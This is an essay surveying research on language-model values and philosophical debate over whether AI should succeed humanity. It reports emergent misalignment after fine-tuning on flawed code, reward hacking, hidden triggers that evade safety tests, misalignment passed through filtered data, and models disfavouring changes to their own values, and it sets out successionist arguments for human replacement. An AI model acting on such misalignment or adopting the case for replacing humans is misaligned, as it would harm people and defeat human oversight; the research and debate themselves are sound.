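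This makes any single exchange rate hard to trust as a description of a model. It does not directly correct the figure of ten American lives for one Japanese life, because Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by another, whereas Mazeika and colleagues compared numbers of lives. Trhlik and colleagues cannot tell whether the setting changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants to read. They add that Anthropic had already reported, in the system card published with Claude Mythos Preview, that preferences shifted with who asked and how, though only in one narrow scenario about welfare.

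Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models respond sensibly when an outcome gets better. They took statements from the same list and, with an AI's help, wrote weaker and stronger versions of each to make a seven-step ladder. A ladder might run from curing a few patients of a disease to curing everyone who has it. They compared every step of 100 ladders with 30 other statements. A model should be at least as likely to choose step five over a given statement as it is to choose step four over that statement.

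Across 16 model versions, an average of only 59.5% of the ladder comparisons got through all seven steps without a reversal. The models could identify the better steps, since they chose the higher step about 97% of the time when they compared two directly. The table gives the results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest. "With reasoning" means the model worked through the question before answering.

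| Version of GPT-5.4 | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three versions, but the largest was less coherent than the middle one. The test is strict, since a single small dip counts as a failure. It can also be too lenient, because a model that ignores the steps and gives the same answer every time will pass. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1% with reasoning, but its choices varied so little from step to step that ignoring the steps may account for part of its score.

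Models did worst on religion and personal freedom and best on the survival of people and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models are reproducing the contradictions in their training data, since people disagree far more about religion than about whether it is good to save lives. This supports Heylighen's claim that models absorb human values, but it also means they absorb human disagreements.

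### Whether preferences guide conduct

Stating a preference has no consequences for a model, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out whatever task they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. Although these findings seem to conflict with the results for GPT-5.4, both may be right, because a model can rank a fixed set of options consistently and still respond erratically when someone improves one of them.

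The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 points on chess's Elo rating scale, which means that, all else equal, a model would choose the more comfortable question about 86% of the time. Developers presumably did not intend this, so it is a small example of training producing a preference nobody asked for. A model that avoids an awkward question when it has an alternative may still answer honestly when it has none. Models also agreed less about which jobs to work on than about which questions to answer, so their preferences may become less similar as they do more practical work.

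Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model will work harder for an outcome it prefers. They had seven models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund something, such as saving lives in a particular country. The researchers had already measured each model's preferences, so they could offer it a prize it had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Other AIs judged the entries without knowing about the prizes.

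Entries for preferred prizes won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models had coherent preferences, since the calculated utilities predicted about 94% of the choices held back for testing. They could also have written better entries. Entries written with a plea for effort in the prompt beat entries written without one 76.8% of the time.

Heylighen would expect this result, since on his view models have no drives that a prize could satisfy. But most of the prizes were good causes, and a conscientious person who cared slightly more about saving Kenyans than Peruvians would probably write an equally good essay for either. Zhou and Ackerman found a clearer effect when they offered prizes that supported harmful causes. Entries written for these prizes won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no prize, even after they removed outright refusals. Developers had probably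 trained the models to oppose these causes, so training seems to affect what models do as well as what they say they prefer.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little more on a particular task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also changed in ways unrelated to code.

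Betley and colleagues asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AIs should enslave humans and dangerous advice for someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

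Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for the flaws, for example to teach a security class. Because the flawed code was identical in the harmful and harmless versions, Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the intention the answers appear to express.

Other researchers have found similar results with bad medical advice and recommendations for extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task properly, can also make misaligned answers more common. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), this has happened both in tasks researchers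 designed for the purpose and in the kind of training developers use for real products.

One explanation is that a model learns many characters from human writing, some of them villains. If fine-tuning strengthens a villain's features, they can show up on any subject. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which has learned from text but not had its developers' further training, so the villains seem to come at least partly from the text. Heylighen is right that models learn human values from what people write, but that writing also describes cruelty.

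Yudkowsky imagined an AI that had every human value except one. Emergent misalignment looks different, because training models in one kind of bad conduct made them worse in many ways. If good conduct is connected in the same way, teaching a model some of it might also teach it much of the rest. Follow-up work that Betley and colleagues review provides some evidence for this. Further training on a small number of harmless examples greatly reduced misalignment, even when the examples came from a different narrow subject. But those connections also make good conduct easier to lose.

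The experiments have limits. Betley and colleagues relied on eight main questions and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. They acknowledge that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. Even the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave acceptable answers most of the time. A model that says AIs should rule the world may not be trying to rule it, and Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as harmful but not directed at a goal.

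### Changing a model's values

An agent with a goal usually has a reason to keep it. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models show a similar tendency. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes would reverse, and measured how much the model favored each future. Larger models favored futures with large reversals less. The researchers say this does not mean current models actively resist changes to their values.

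The strength of this attitude also seems to depend on the setting. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of the seven world regions that Trhlik and colleagues asked about. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings. This much variation suggests that the preference may not be firm.

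Developers can change what models prefer. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of an imaginary assembly of citizens, with profiles taken from US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to situations not covered in training. It is harder to know whether such a change is complete.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the training data, training the model further to be helpful, honest and harmless, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts include an instruction to behave badly so that the model is less likely to do so elsewhere. All three could make a model look safe on standard tests. Yet when a question contained certain triggers, the model could be as broadly misaligned as an untreated one. Developers may not be able to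 guess these triggers in advance.

AIs can also pass bad behaviour to one another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. Carlsmith worried about the effort of checking whether one's successors share one's values. If AIs produce much of the training data for later AIs, people will have to check material that looks harmless to them.

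### From knowing human values to acting on them

Language models contain a great deal of information about what people value, but a more capable model will not necessarily behave better. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine studies, with 3,895 participants in total, which found that people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral. In two of the studies, participants who read that a breakthrough had made an AI more intelligent rated it as more moral, but also as more dangerous.

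Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that, among today's models, the more capable ones agree better with human moral intuitions. But they attribute this mostly to deliberate and expensive work by developers. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers or on written principles, and then look for ways to make them misbehave. A capable model without this training does not agree with those intuitions as well. If competition led developers to spend less on this work, models could become more intelligent without behaving any better.

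Betley and colleagues' experiment also suggests that a model can know what people consider wrong and still recommend it. After training on 6,000 pieces of flawed code, GPT-4o sometimes recommended slavery, though the training is unlikely to have erased its knowledge that people think slavery is wrong. This resembles Dung's professor of moral philosophy, who understands morality and is unmoved by it. Railton could reply that the model never had the moral sensitivity he describes, because it had learned what people say about right and wrong without learning to respond to it.

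Heylighen could reply that the model still had no goal of its own and was only imitating a villain. Even if so, a model that imitates a villain while running someone's computer can do the same damage as one with a villain's motives. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions, so developers can evidently get a model to act on much of what it knows about human values, at least when the questions are easy.

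### From today's models to a superintelligence

These findings are difficult to extend to a superintelligence because the trends are mixed. Larger models have been more opposed to coercion, which is reassuring, but also more opposed to having their values changed. In most model families, fine-tuning has also made the larger models misaligned more often. All these trends come from systems answering fairly short questions, and they may not hold for a system that runs an economy.

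Heylighen argues more generally that a superintelligence with an inhuman goal is impossible. Any action has countless possible consequences, and no computer could examine them all. A mind therefore needs values to pick out the relevant ones, just as an animal uses bitterness to reject a berry without working out whether it is poisonous. He concludes that no real machine could calculate how best to fill the universe with paperclips.

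Heylighen's argument is a good objection to an AI that calculates everything from a single formula. But to be dangerous, a superintelligence would only need a better plan than its opponents could find, not the best possible one. The argument also doesn't show that the values have to be human. A wasp can tell what is relevant to it without having human values. An AI might learn from human writing which facts matter to people and use that knowledge to pursue something else.

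A superintelligence's values depend largely on how people build it. One that grows out of language models may begin with human values in roughly their present confused form, but human writing may have less influence on the goals of one trained mostly through reinforcement learning. Heylighen's claim that language models have no goals of their own would be less reassuring if developers gave later systems lasting goals, and Carlsmith's account of competition suggests why some would.

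A superintelligence would also reason far more than GPT-5.4, which may make its values more coherent. It would then have to resolve contradictions that today's models repeat, such as those about religion and personal freedom. People who reflect on these questions reach different answers, and an AI that learned from all of them could settle on an answer that most of them would reject.

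## The view that AI successors could be as good as humans or better

An AI could arrive at values that most people would reject and still bring about a good future. Successionists go further and would let AIs take humanity's place. The quarrel between Larry Page and Elon Musk made this view famous, but people held it before Page co-founded Google.

### Mind children and worthy successors

In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) foresaw a world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" had taken over. People once passed on almost everything through their genes, but they now keep a vast store of knowledge in libraries and computers, and machines do more each year to maintain it. Moravec argued that once machines could also repair, copy and improve themselves, human culture would no longer need human biology. He saw this as a gain because much of what a person learns dies with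 them, while their genes usually survive in children and relatives.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) describes a gentler future than he had a few years earlier. He expects robots to run the economy while taxes on robot companies fund a pension for everyone. Only humans will ever have the vote. Page worried about people enslaving digital minds, but Moravec has few qualms about making robots serve people, because people could build robots that enjoy it. Anyone who wants to become a superintelligent machine must leave Earth, giving up the vote and the pension in return for enough money to settle in space.

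Moravec thinks that beings in space that fall behind are likely to be eaten by their neighbours, and that this may be the usual fate of humans who leave Earth too late. He still expects decency to survive, because immortals would remember who had cheated them. But such decency would do little for pensioners on Earth, because they have nothing to trade.

Sutton (2026) is more enthusiastic. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, he suggests viewing AI as the "inevitable next big step" in the development of the universe, and says people should then embrace it with courage and pride. He also wants people to avoid controlling AI centrally out of fear. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he thinks part of humanity's role in the universe is to create intelligent machines that will themselves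 design new things. Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes him comparing AIs to children, whom parents guide and teach rather than control like machines.

Moravec wrote in 1994 that humanity might produce a "worthy successor". Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, uses the same phrase, and in September 2025 he held an invitation-only Worthy Successor symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes his talk. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame, perhaps the most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. He asked why people shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have kinds of bliss that humans cannot imagine.

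The audience applauded loudly. Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and says the view is no longer fringe. Attendance is weak evidence of this, since one of the speakers, former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool.

The guests also disagreed among themselves. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI, though he expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher at an AI company didn't mind if nobody did, because AIs have learned from human writing and so, he said, the human spirit would in some sense live on. This fits badly with Faggella's picture. If the AIs felt nothing, they would preserve what humans wrote about experience, but the experience itself would be gone.

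### Inevitable, permissible, good or required

The prediction that AI will replace humanity does not imply the moral claims that replacement would be permissible, that it would be good, or that people ought to bring it about.

They also do not simply follow from one another. Replacement might be permissible without being good, just as a couple may choose to have no children even if the world would be better with those children in it. It might be good but not permissible if it could only be brought about by forcing it on people who objected. And it might be both without being required, because people are not always obliged to do the best thing they can.

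Sutton argues that people should embrace AI because it is inevitable. But death is inevitable too, and most people don't embrace it as soon as they can. Even if AIs will eventually take over, it matters when they do and what they are like. BetaKit quotes Sutton calling the development of human-like intelligence inevitable, but someone could agree with that and still expect humans to stay in charge. Rifat writes in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton separately argued in 2023 that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AIs autonomy one day.

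Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, appeals to physics. In a passage Kulveit quotes, the movement claims that the universe favours futures in which matter has adapted to capture more energy and turn it into entropy, and aims to speed this process up. If the physics is right, it describes a tendency but gives no one a reason to help it along. A forest fire also turns a great deal of stored energy into heat, so a process isn't worth speeding up just because it does this.

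### The argument for stepping aside

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) gives the most careful argument that replacing humans would be good. Shiller assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, so that they could fall in love or write novels about self-doubt. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

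He also needs a moral premise, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Under this principle, people who can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice should do so, even if this changes who those generations are. He supports it by comparing it to a view most people accept, that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by doing far greater harm to future people, for example by heating the planet.

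Large policies complicate this comparison because they affect who meets whom and therefore who is born. Someone living in a much hotter world in 2200 would probably never have existed under a different climate policy. If her life is worth living, the policy has not made her worse off. If the policy was still wrong, it must be because people chose a worse-off population over a better-off one. But then, Shiller argues, it is hard to deny that they also have some reason to choose a population that is better off still. He adds that almost every important policy will do both good and harm in the distant future, so if only the harm counted, people could hardly do anything.

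The argument's remaining premises are that human lives are far from ideal, and that the land, energy and materials that keep a human alive could support artificial creatures with better lives. The conclusion is that humanity should arrange its own extinction once people can make such creatures.

Shiller does not want anyone to use force or commit suicide, and he would not bar people from having children. Each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He claims only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing", and leaves open whether humanity would be doing wrong if it refused.

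Some people think that struggle and failure give human life its depth. Shiller largely agrees, but he points out that people could design artificial creatures to struggle too. He adds that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal lifespan and amount of misery. Others would rather improve humans than replace them. Shiller answers that the human body wasn't designed to be easy to repair, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of farmland. Still others value humans for the variety they add to the world. He replies that artificial creatures could be more varied, and that people could keep a small number of humans if the species was worth preserving.

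This last concession weakens Shiller's argument more than he admits. He writes about the Earth's resources, which people and artificial creatures would have to divide. But the Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, and ten billion humans can live around one of them. If artificial creatures can settle the others, humanity is already the small population that Shiller would allow. His argument would then be a reason to fill other star systems with happy machines, but hardly any reason to remove humans from Earth.

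The principle also applies only when people now would lose comparatively little. Someone who badly wants grandchildren might lose a great deal if humanity ended, even if nobody died early. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that artificial offspring could make people's lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after everyone now alive has died. That might soften the loss. But parents who have one child do not usually conclude that they should give up another, and Danaher's argument for creating artificial offspring works just as well if human children go on being born.

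Shiller accepts that sceptics may reject his conclusion and infer that one of his assumptions is false. He thinks it is very reasonable to doubt that anyone could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious. But he warns people who find his conclusion repugnant not to rely on this doubt alone, since a better understanding of minds might remove it and leave them with no other objection.

### Whether the case for delay favours one species

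Many people who want to slow AI down would say that they are as impartial as Shiller. They usually argue from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. If a catastrophe ended civilisation, nearly all the value the future might have held would be lost. Reaching that future a few years late would lose very little in comparison. They conclude that people should delay AI if doing so makes a catastrophe even slightly less likely.

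Matthew Barnett, who has written about AI's economic effects, argues that this reasoning depends on a hidden preference for the human species. It works well for an asteroid, which would leave no successor, but an AI that wiped out humanity might go on to build a civilisation across the galaxies. If its members were conscious, their lives would count for as much as human ones. Barnett doesn't deny that human extinction would be terrible for the people who died, but he objects that longtermists treat it as the loss of almost all future value, which follows only if AI lives are worth much less than human lives.

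He accepts that there could be impartial reasons to expect this, since AIs might not be conscious or might care less than humans do about welfare. But he thinks advocates of delay rarely provide evidence for either claim, and that AIs could equally turn out to be more conscious than humans or more concerned with the welfare of others. In a companion essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he suspects that many people are picturing a paperclip maximiser. He cites a Twitter poll he ran, though a poll can't show what AIs will be like.

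Barnett is right that the comparison needs evidence, but a longtermist needs little of it. Suppose civilisation will last a billion years and every year is equally valuable. Delaying AI by ten years then loses one part in 100 million of the future's value. If the delay makes an AI takeover one percentage point less likely, it is worthwhile as long as a future run by those AIs would, on average, be more than one part in a million worse than one run by humans. Someone who is very unsure about AI civilisation, but thinks it slightly more likely to be worse than better, should favour delay. If she thinks it slightly more likely to be better, this calculation gives her no reason to delay.

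So it is crucial whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than a human one, and Yudkowsky has offered an impartial reason to expect it to be worse. He objects to a universe of paperclips because nobody in it would have a life worth living. His argument may be wrong, since today's language models have picked up far more of human values than a paperclip maximiser would, which supports Barnett's view. But people who accept Yudkowsky's argument don't rely on a preference for their own species, even if they also have one.

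Barnett also compares replacement by AI with the ordinary succession of generations. Every generation dies and leaves the world to people who did not exist when it was born. The comparison fits Shiller's slow decline in human numbers, but not a violent takeover, because children don't normally kill their parents to take what they own.

### What a good successor would need

Paul Christiano thinks that comparing AIs to children is misleading even when nobody dies. AI companies build their systems to do useful work, so the result might have more in common with a corporation than with a child. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies and pursuing a goal distantly derived from profit. That might be valuable, but people's fondness for children is not a reason to think it would be.

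Christiano distinguishes whether an AI's welfare matters from whether it wants good things. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary on his argument, compares AIs with animals, which many people think deserve moral consideration. A cow's suffering matters, but that doesn't qualify it to make important decisions. Similarly, an AI might deserve kindness and still have terrible plans for the universe. Christiano thinks the long-run future depends mostly on what the AI wants, and he worries that sympathy will confuse people, because companies will be able to build AIs that are very good at evoking it.

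He counts an AI as a good successor only if he would rather hand it the universe than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. By "aligned" he means that the AI tries to do what people want it to do. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must produce at least 90% as much value as an aligned AI. He guessed that unaligned AIs pursuing their own aims would on average recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them. He thought that with more reflection this figure could fall to zero or rise above 90%. On his numbers, the average unaligned AI falls far short of the standard, but some might meet it.

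Christiano's candidate is a simulated civilisation. People would run a simulation of Earth until evolution in it produced a civilisation slightly less mature than their own, then give that civilisation control of the real world. If both civilisations came from the same range of possible civilisations, people would have little reason to expect the simulated one to do worse than they would. If every civilisation did this instead of risking extinction, they would in effect be swapping worlds. Selfish civilisations might take the new world and refuse to give up their own, so Christiano would first test whether the simulated people were willing to make the same offer to others.

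He knows the plan is wildly impractical, and offers it to show that a good successor need not be human or obey humans. However, a successor that passed the test for generosity would already share something that people value. Yudkowsky could accept the example and still claim that a good future must inherit human values, since the simulated people would have acquired similar values in a similar way.

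On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that he would want AI successors to be conscious, but he isn't sure they would be. In humans, consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing like them. He would also be more willing to accept AIs that were clearly separate individuals. Millions of copies of a single model are already running, but a large group of copies might act more like a hive than a nation.

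Alexander would like AI successors to have art, philosophy and curiosity too. A paperclip maximiser would study physics because it is useful for making paperclips, but it might have no use for music, which seems to be a by-product of how human brains work. AIs could meet all of Alexander's conditions but fail Christiano's if they had rich inner lives and used the rest of the universe for something worthless or cruel.

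Alexander does not expect humans to avoid the problem by merging with AI. Surgeons could implant guns in people's arms, he argues, but it would be a terrible idea, and AI is harder to merge with than a gun. For about ten years, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone at chess, but now the human adds nothing.

Even if people knew how to build an AI that would probably be a good successor, Christiano would prefer an aligned AI. People who kept control could think for longer and hand the world over later, but once they did, they could not take it back from a superintelligence that didn't want to return it. Kulveit adds that humans are nowhere near as wise as they could become, individually or together, and that a wiser humanity would be in a better position to decide.

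An AI could have reasons to wait before destroying humanity even if it does not care about humans. Chakrabarti (2025) updates a letter that asks future AIs to spare humanity, with reasons meant to appeal even to such an AI. One is that the AI will know much more later than it does now. Even if it could bring humans back after destroying them, doing so might take more resources than leaving them alone.

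Waiting could also lead to an irreversible outcome if the humans who kept control permanently locked in bad values or used the time to build AIs that suffered. Christiano's argument works only if people keep the question open while they wait.

### Three futures compared

Theories of what makes an outcome good disagree about replacing humans with AIs. To see where, suppose the same resources could support any one of three futures. In the first, 10 billion people flourish with the help of AIs that feel nothing. Each person has a welfare of 80, on a scale where zero is a life with equal amounts of good and bad. In the second, there are no people but 100 billion conscious AIs. In the third, there are only very capable AIs that do science and build cities but experience nothing.

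No one knows how good the AIs' lives would be, so the table gives two versions. In the first, their lives are excellent, as Shiller hopes, and score 90 each. In the second, their lives are only modestly good and score 20 each. The numbers are invented, and the totals are in billions.

| Theory | People with AI | Conscious AIs alone | AIs without experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, AI lives at 90 | 800 | 9,000 | 0 |
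| Total welfare, AI lives at 20 | 800 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Critical level of 15, AI lives at 90 | 650 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Critical level of 15, AI lives at 20 | 650 | 500 | 0 |
| Person-affecting | First | Joint last | Joint last |
| Objective list | First or second | First or second | Last |
| Preserving what is valuable | First | Second | Last |

If total welfare is what matters, the conscious AIs are the better outcome in both versions. Even when each AI has a much worse life than a human, there are enough AIs that their total welfare is higher. Humans have no special place on this view. They are one way of turning resources into welfare, and in the example they need more resources than the AIs to produce the same amount.

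Critical-level theories count a life as an improvement only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 15, a vast number of modest AI lives is worth less than a smaller number of good human ones. With a threshold of 25, the humans would score 550 and the modest AIs −500, which is worse than a universe in which nobody feels anything. But if the AIs' lives are excellent, a critical level gives no reason to prefer humans.

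Uncertainty about whether the AIs are conscious lowers their scores but may not change the ranking. Someone who judges by total welfare should prefer the AIs with excellent lives if she thinks the chance that they are conscious is more than about 9%, since 9% of 9,000 is slightly more than 800. For the AIs with modest lives, the chance would have to be more than 40%. But acting on such a calculation straight away would be reckless if people could learn more by waiting.

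This is a reason to keep humans in charge even if only total welfare matters. People know that they are conscious, and many care whether others are. While they remain in charge, they might notice that a proposed successor feels nothing or is suffering. An unconscious AI pursuing some other goal would have no reason to check. This reason would become much weaker once people had good evidence that a successor was conscious and wanted good things.

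On person-affecting theories, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. In the version used here, that means somebody who is alive now or who will exist whatever people decide. The AIs would not exist unless people made them, so their happiness gives nobody a reason to create them, and the table ranks a galaxy of blissful AIs no higher than a galaxy of unfeeling ones. The ranking depends almost entirely on what happens to the eight billion people alive today. If AIs killed them, it would be a catastrophe. If humanity slowly dwindled, as Shiller proposes, their main loss would be the descendants they had hoped for, and the three futures would be much closer in value.

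Concern for people now alive can also be a reason not to delay AI. Barnett points out that advanced AI might cure diseases and slow ageing, and that many people will die if it comes late. He thinks anyone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15% has a practical reason to want AI sooner, but agrees that delay makes sense for someone who puts it very high, such as above 50%.

By a rough calculation, the total risk seems to matter less than how much of it a delay would remove. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If AI ended all these deaths as soon as it arrived, about 7.5% of people would die during a ten-year delay who could otherwise have been saved. For people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 7.5 percentage points. A realistic threshold would be lower, because no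 technology would stop every death at once.

Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life good whether or not anyone enjoys or wants them. Conscious AIs could have all of these, perhaps more fully than humans do. Friendship seems to require the ability to care, so unfeeling AIs might lack it. But they might prove theorems, and some philosophers might count this as knowledge or achievement, so their future could still have some value.

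Humans would add something unique only if the list included a good that AIs could not have. Shiller looks for one and finds naturalness, since nothing people design can be the product of undirected natural forces. He thinks treating this as an important virtue would be arbitrary. Variety is a better candidate, because a universe with both humans and AIs contains more kinds of life than a universe with AIs alone, however varied the AIs are.

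Humans matter most in themselves if people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, not just to produce as much value as possible. If a museum burned a Rembrandt to make room for a slightly better painting, its collection would improve, but most visitors would think it had done something terrible. On this view, humanity and its languages, music and friendships are worth keeping even if something better could replace them. Conscious AIs come second because they might go on playing the music and speaking the languages, whereas unfeeling AIs could store recordings but nobody would hear them.

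A defender of this view can still accept that a large enough improvement would justify the loss. Shiller would also say that a small number of humans is enough to preserve the species. But so few people might not preserve what people value about humanity. A few thousand people on a reserve could keep the species going without maintaining its universities, its cities or most of its languages.

In the table, people and conscious AIs compete for the same resources. If the AIs had a million times more resources than people needed, keeping the people would reduce total welfare by less than one part in a million. But on the person-affecting and preservation views, losing the people could be the greatest loss of all. Someone who is unsure which theory is true therefore has a strong reason to prefer a future with both people and conscious AIs.

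### Why AI developers might come to believe it

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but his essay is mainly about why it spreads. Most people working to make AI more powerful have heard the argument that it could destroy humanity, and they also want to think of themselves as good. These beliefs clash, and psychologists call the resulting discomfort cognitive dissonance. Kulveit adds other sources of distress, such as sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of a catastrophe and the wish to be on the winning side.

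The idea that AIs are humanity's rightful heirs may spread whether or not it is true, because it relieves this distress. It implies that the people building AI are heroes on the right side of history and that the future will be good. Kulveit thinks people formed the idea from attitudes that were already popular, including disgust at human cruelty, opposition to racism and the belief that progress cannot be stopped. Chatbots may now help spread it, since those that claim to be conscious can attract people who want to protect them, although AI companies often train their models to deny being conscious.

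He thinks successionism is less common among developers than other reactions, such as telling themselves that the risk is small or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first.

The explanation is plausible, but Kulveit supports it with quotations rather than measurements. If he is right, people should find successionism more attractive the closer they are to building very powerful AI, which a survey could test. The researcher Vox met over drinks fits this pattern, but Moravec fits it less well. He built robots for a living, but when he published *Mind Children*, no robot could pick up chess pieces as well as an ordinary person, so he had little reason to feel guilty about ending the world.

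Even a correct explanation of why people believe in successionism would not show that it is false. A child who believes that the Earth is round only because she wants to please her teacher is still right. A commenter on Kulveit's post objected that he had analysed his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write a very similar post about people who fear AI. Kulveit does offer some direct arguments in an appendix, including that most people want their children to inherit the future and that successionists could probably get their way only by force or trickery. Shiller, who rules out force, would at least have to explain how everyone else would come to agree.

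Shiller says that creatures attached to their own existence will naturally resist his conclusion, and that the same kind of attachment makes people favour their own sex or race. Anyone who is suspicious of a belief because it is comforting has similar reason to be suspicious of a belief that flatters their own species.

If developers would be drawn to successionism whether or not it was true, its popularity among them is weak evidence for it. The same goes for the near-universal human opinion that the future ought to belong to humans. But when people say they want their children to inherit the world, they may be expressing a desire rather than an opinion about what would be best, and Shiller's point about bias does not show that they are wrong to want it.

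## The view that people may prefer a human future without proof that it is best

A farmer can hope that her grandchildren will take over the farm without believing they would run it best. Many people seem to want a human future in the same way. At least five arguments support this attitude. Two of them conflict with moral realism, or at least with the kind that holds a single moral ranking to be true for every mind. Realists can accept the other three, so someone unsure about realism can still have a case for preferring humanity.

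### Value from a human point of view

In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams denies that there is a cosmic scale of importance on which humans could rank. He therefore disagrees both with Renaissance writers who praised human dignity and thought that humans ranked high, and with Bertrand Russell, who was impressed by the size of the universe and the shortness of human life and seems to have thought that they ranked very low. Without such a scale, human activities can matter only from some creature's point of view, such as that of humans.

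Rescuers who hear that there are human beings in a burning building do all they can to save them, without asking anything more about them. Williams argues that rescuers need only believe that humans are more important to us, not that humans are simply more important than other animals, as a critic may charge. Likewise, people who spray insecticide need not claim that the world is better if humans flourish than if insects do. Williams doubts that anyone can make sense of such a claim. Even if someone could, it isn't clear why the comparison should favor humans, since the spread and variety of insects are among evolution's most spectacular results.

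Sigal Samuel, who reported on the Worthy Successor symposium for Vox, applies the same idea to AI. When successionists say that a more valuable species should take over, she asks who it would be more valuable to. She writes that value is "always value to someone", and that humans are valuable to themselves.

The argument assumes that things have value only from somebody's point of view and that humans are entitled to judge from theirs. If both are true, no outside ranking of futures can override human judgment. A realist who thinks some futures are better than others no matter who is judging will reject the first assumption.

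A successionist could accept that premise and still resist the conclusion. If AIs enjoyed their lives, those lives would be valuable to the AIs, and the successionist could propose adding up the value to everyone. Williams objects that nobody has a point of view from which to add it up. Some utilitarians try to correct people's narrow sympathies by imagining an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and takes it all on equally. Williams thinks that doing this for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who truly acted on it would destroy the planet if they could. In his view, people's inability to care equally about everything isn't a prejudice, because they need it to stay sane.

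This shows that nobody could feel all suffering equally, but people don't have to feel suffering to count it impartially. A health minister can choose the vaccine that saves more lives without imagining each patient. She could also count the joys that Williams leaves out of the observer's experience, which might make destroying the planet look much less attractive. Williams can reply that her reason for counting patients equally is itself a human value. But some humans do value impartiality, and the absence of a cosmic scale doesn't show that they should stop.

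The argument also applies to AIs. If humans may judge the future by its value to humans, an AI with its own point of view may judge it by its value to AIs. Humans would be permitted to prefer a human future, but would have no reason to expect an AI to agree.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, says people often ask her why her definition of value should require biological humans. She agrees that such a definition would be hard to justify, and says she objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind. She prefers her relatives to randomly chosen people with similar traits, and she would not kill or sterilise them so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She could understand someone who thought human extinction was inevitable and wanted AIs to carry on afterwards, but she objects to people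 who say humanity should choose extinction.

Her argument assumes that some relationships give people reasons that outsiders lack, and that belonging to the same species is such a relationship. Neither claim requires anti-realism. A realist can believe that a father objectively ought to feed his own children first, and can extend this kind of agent-relative reason to humanity.

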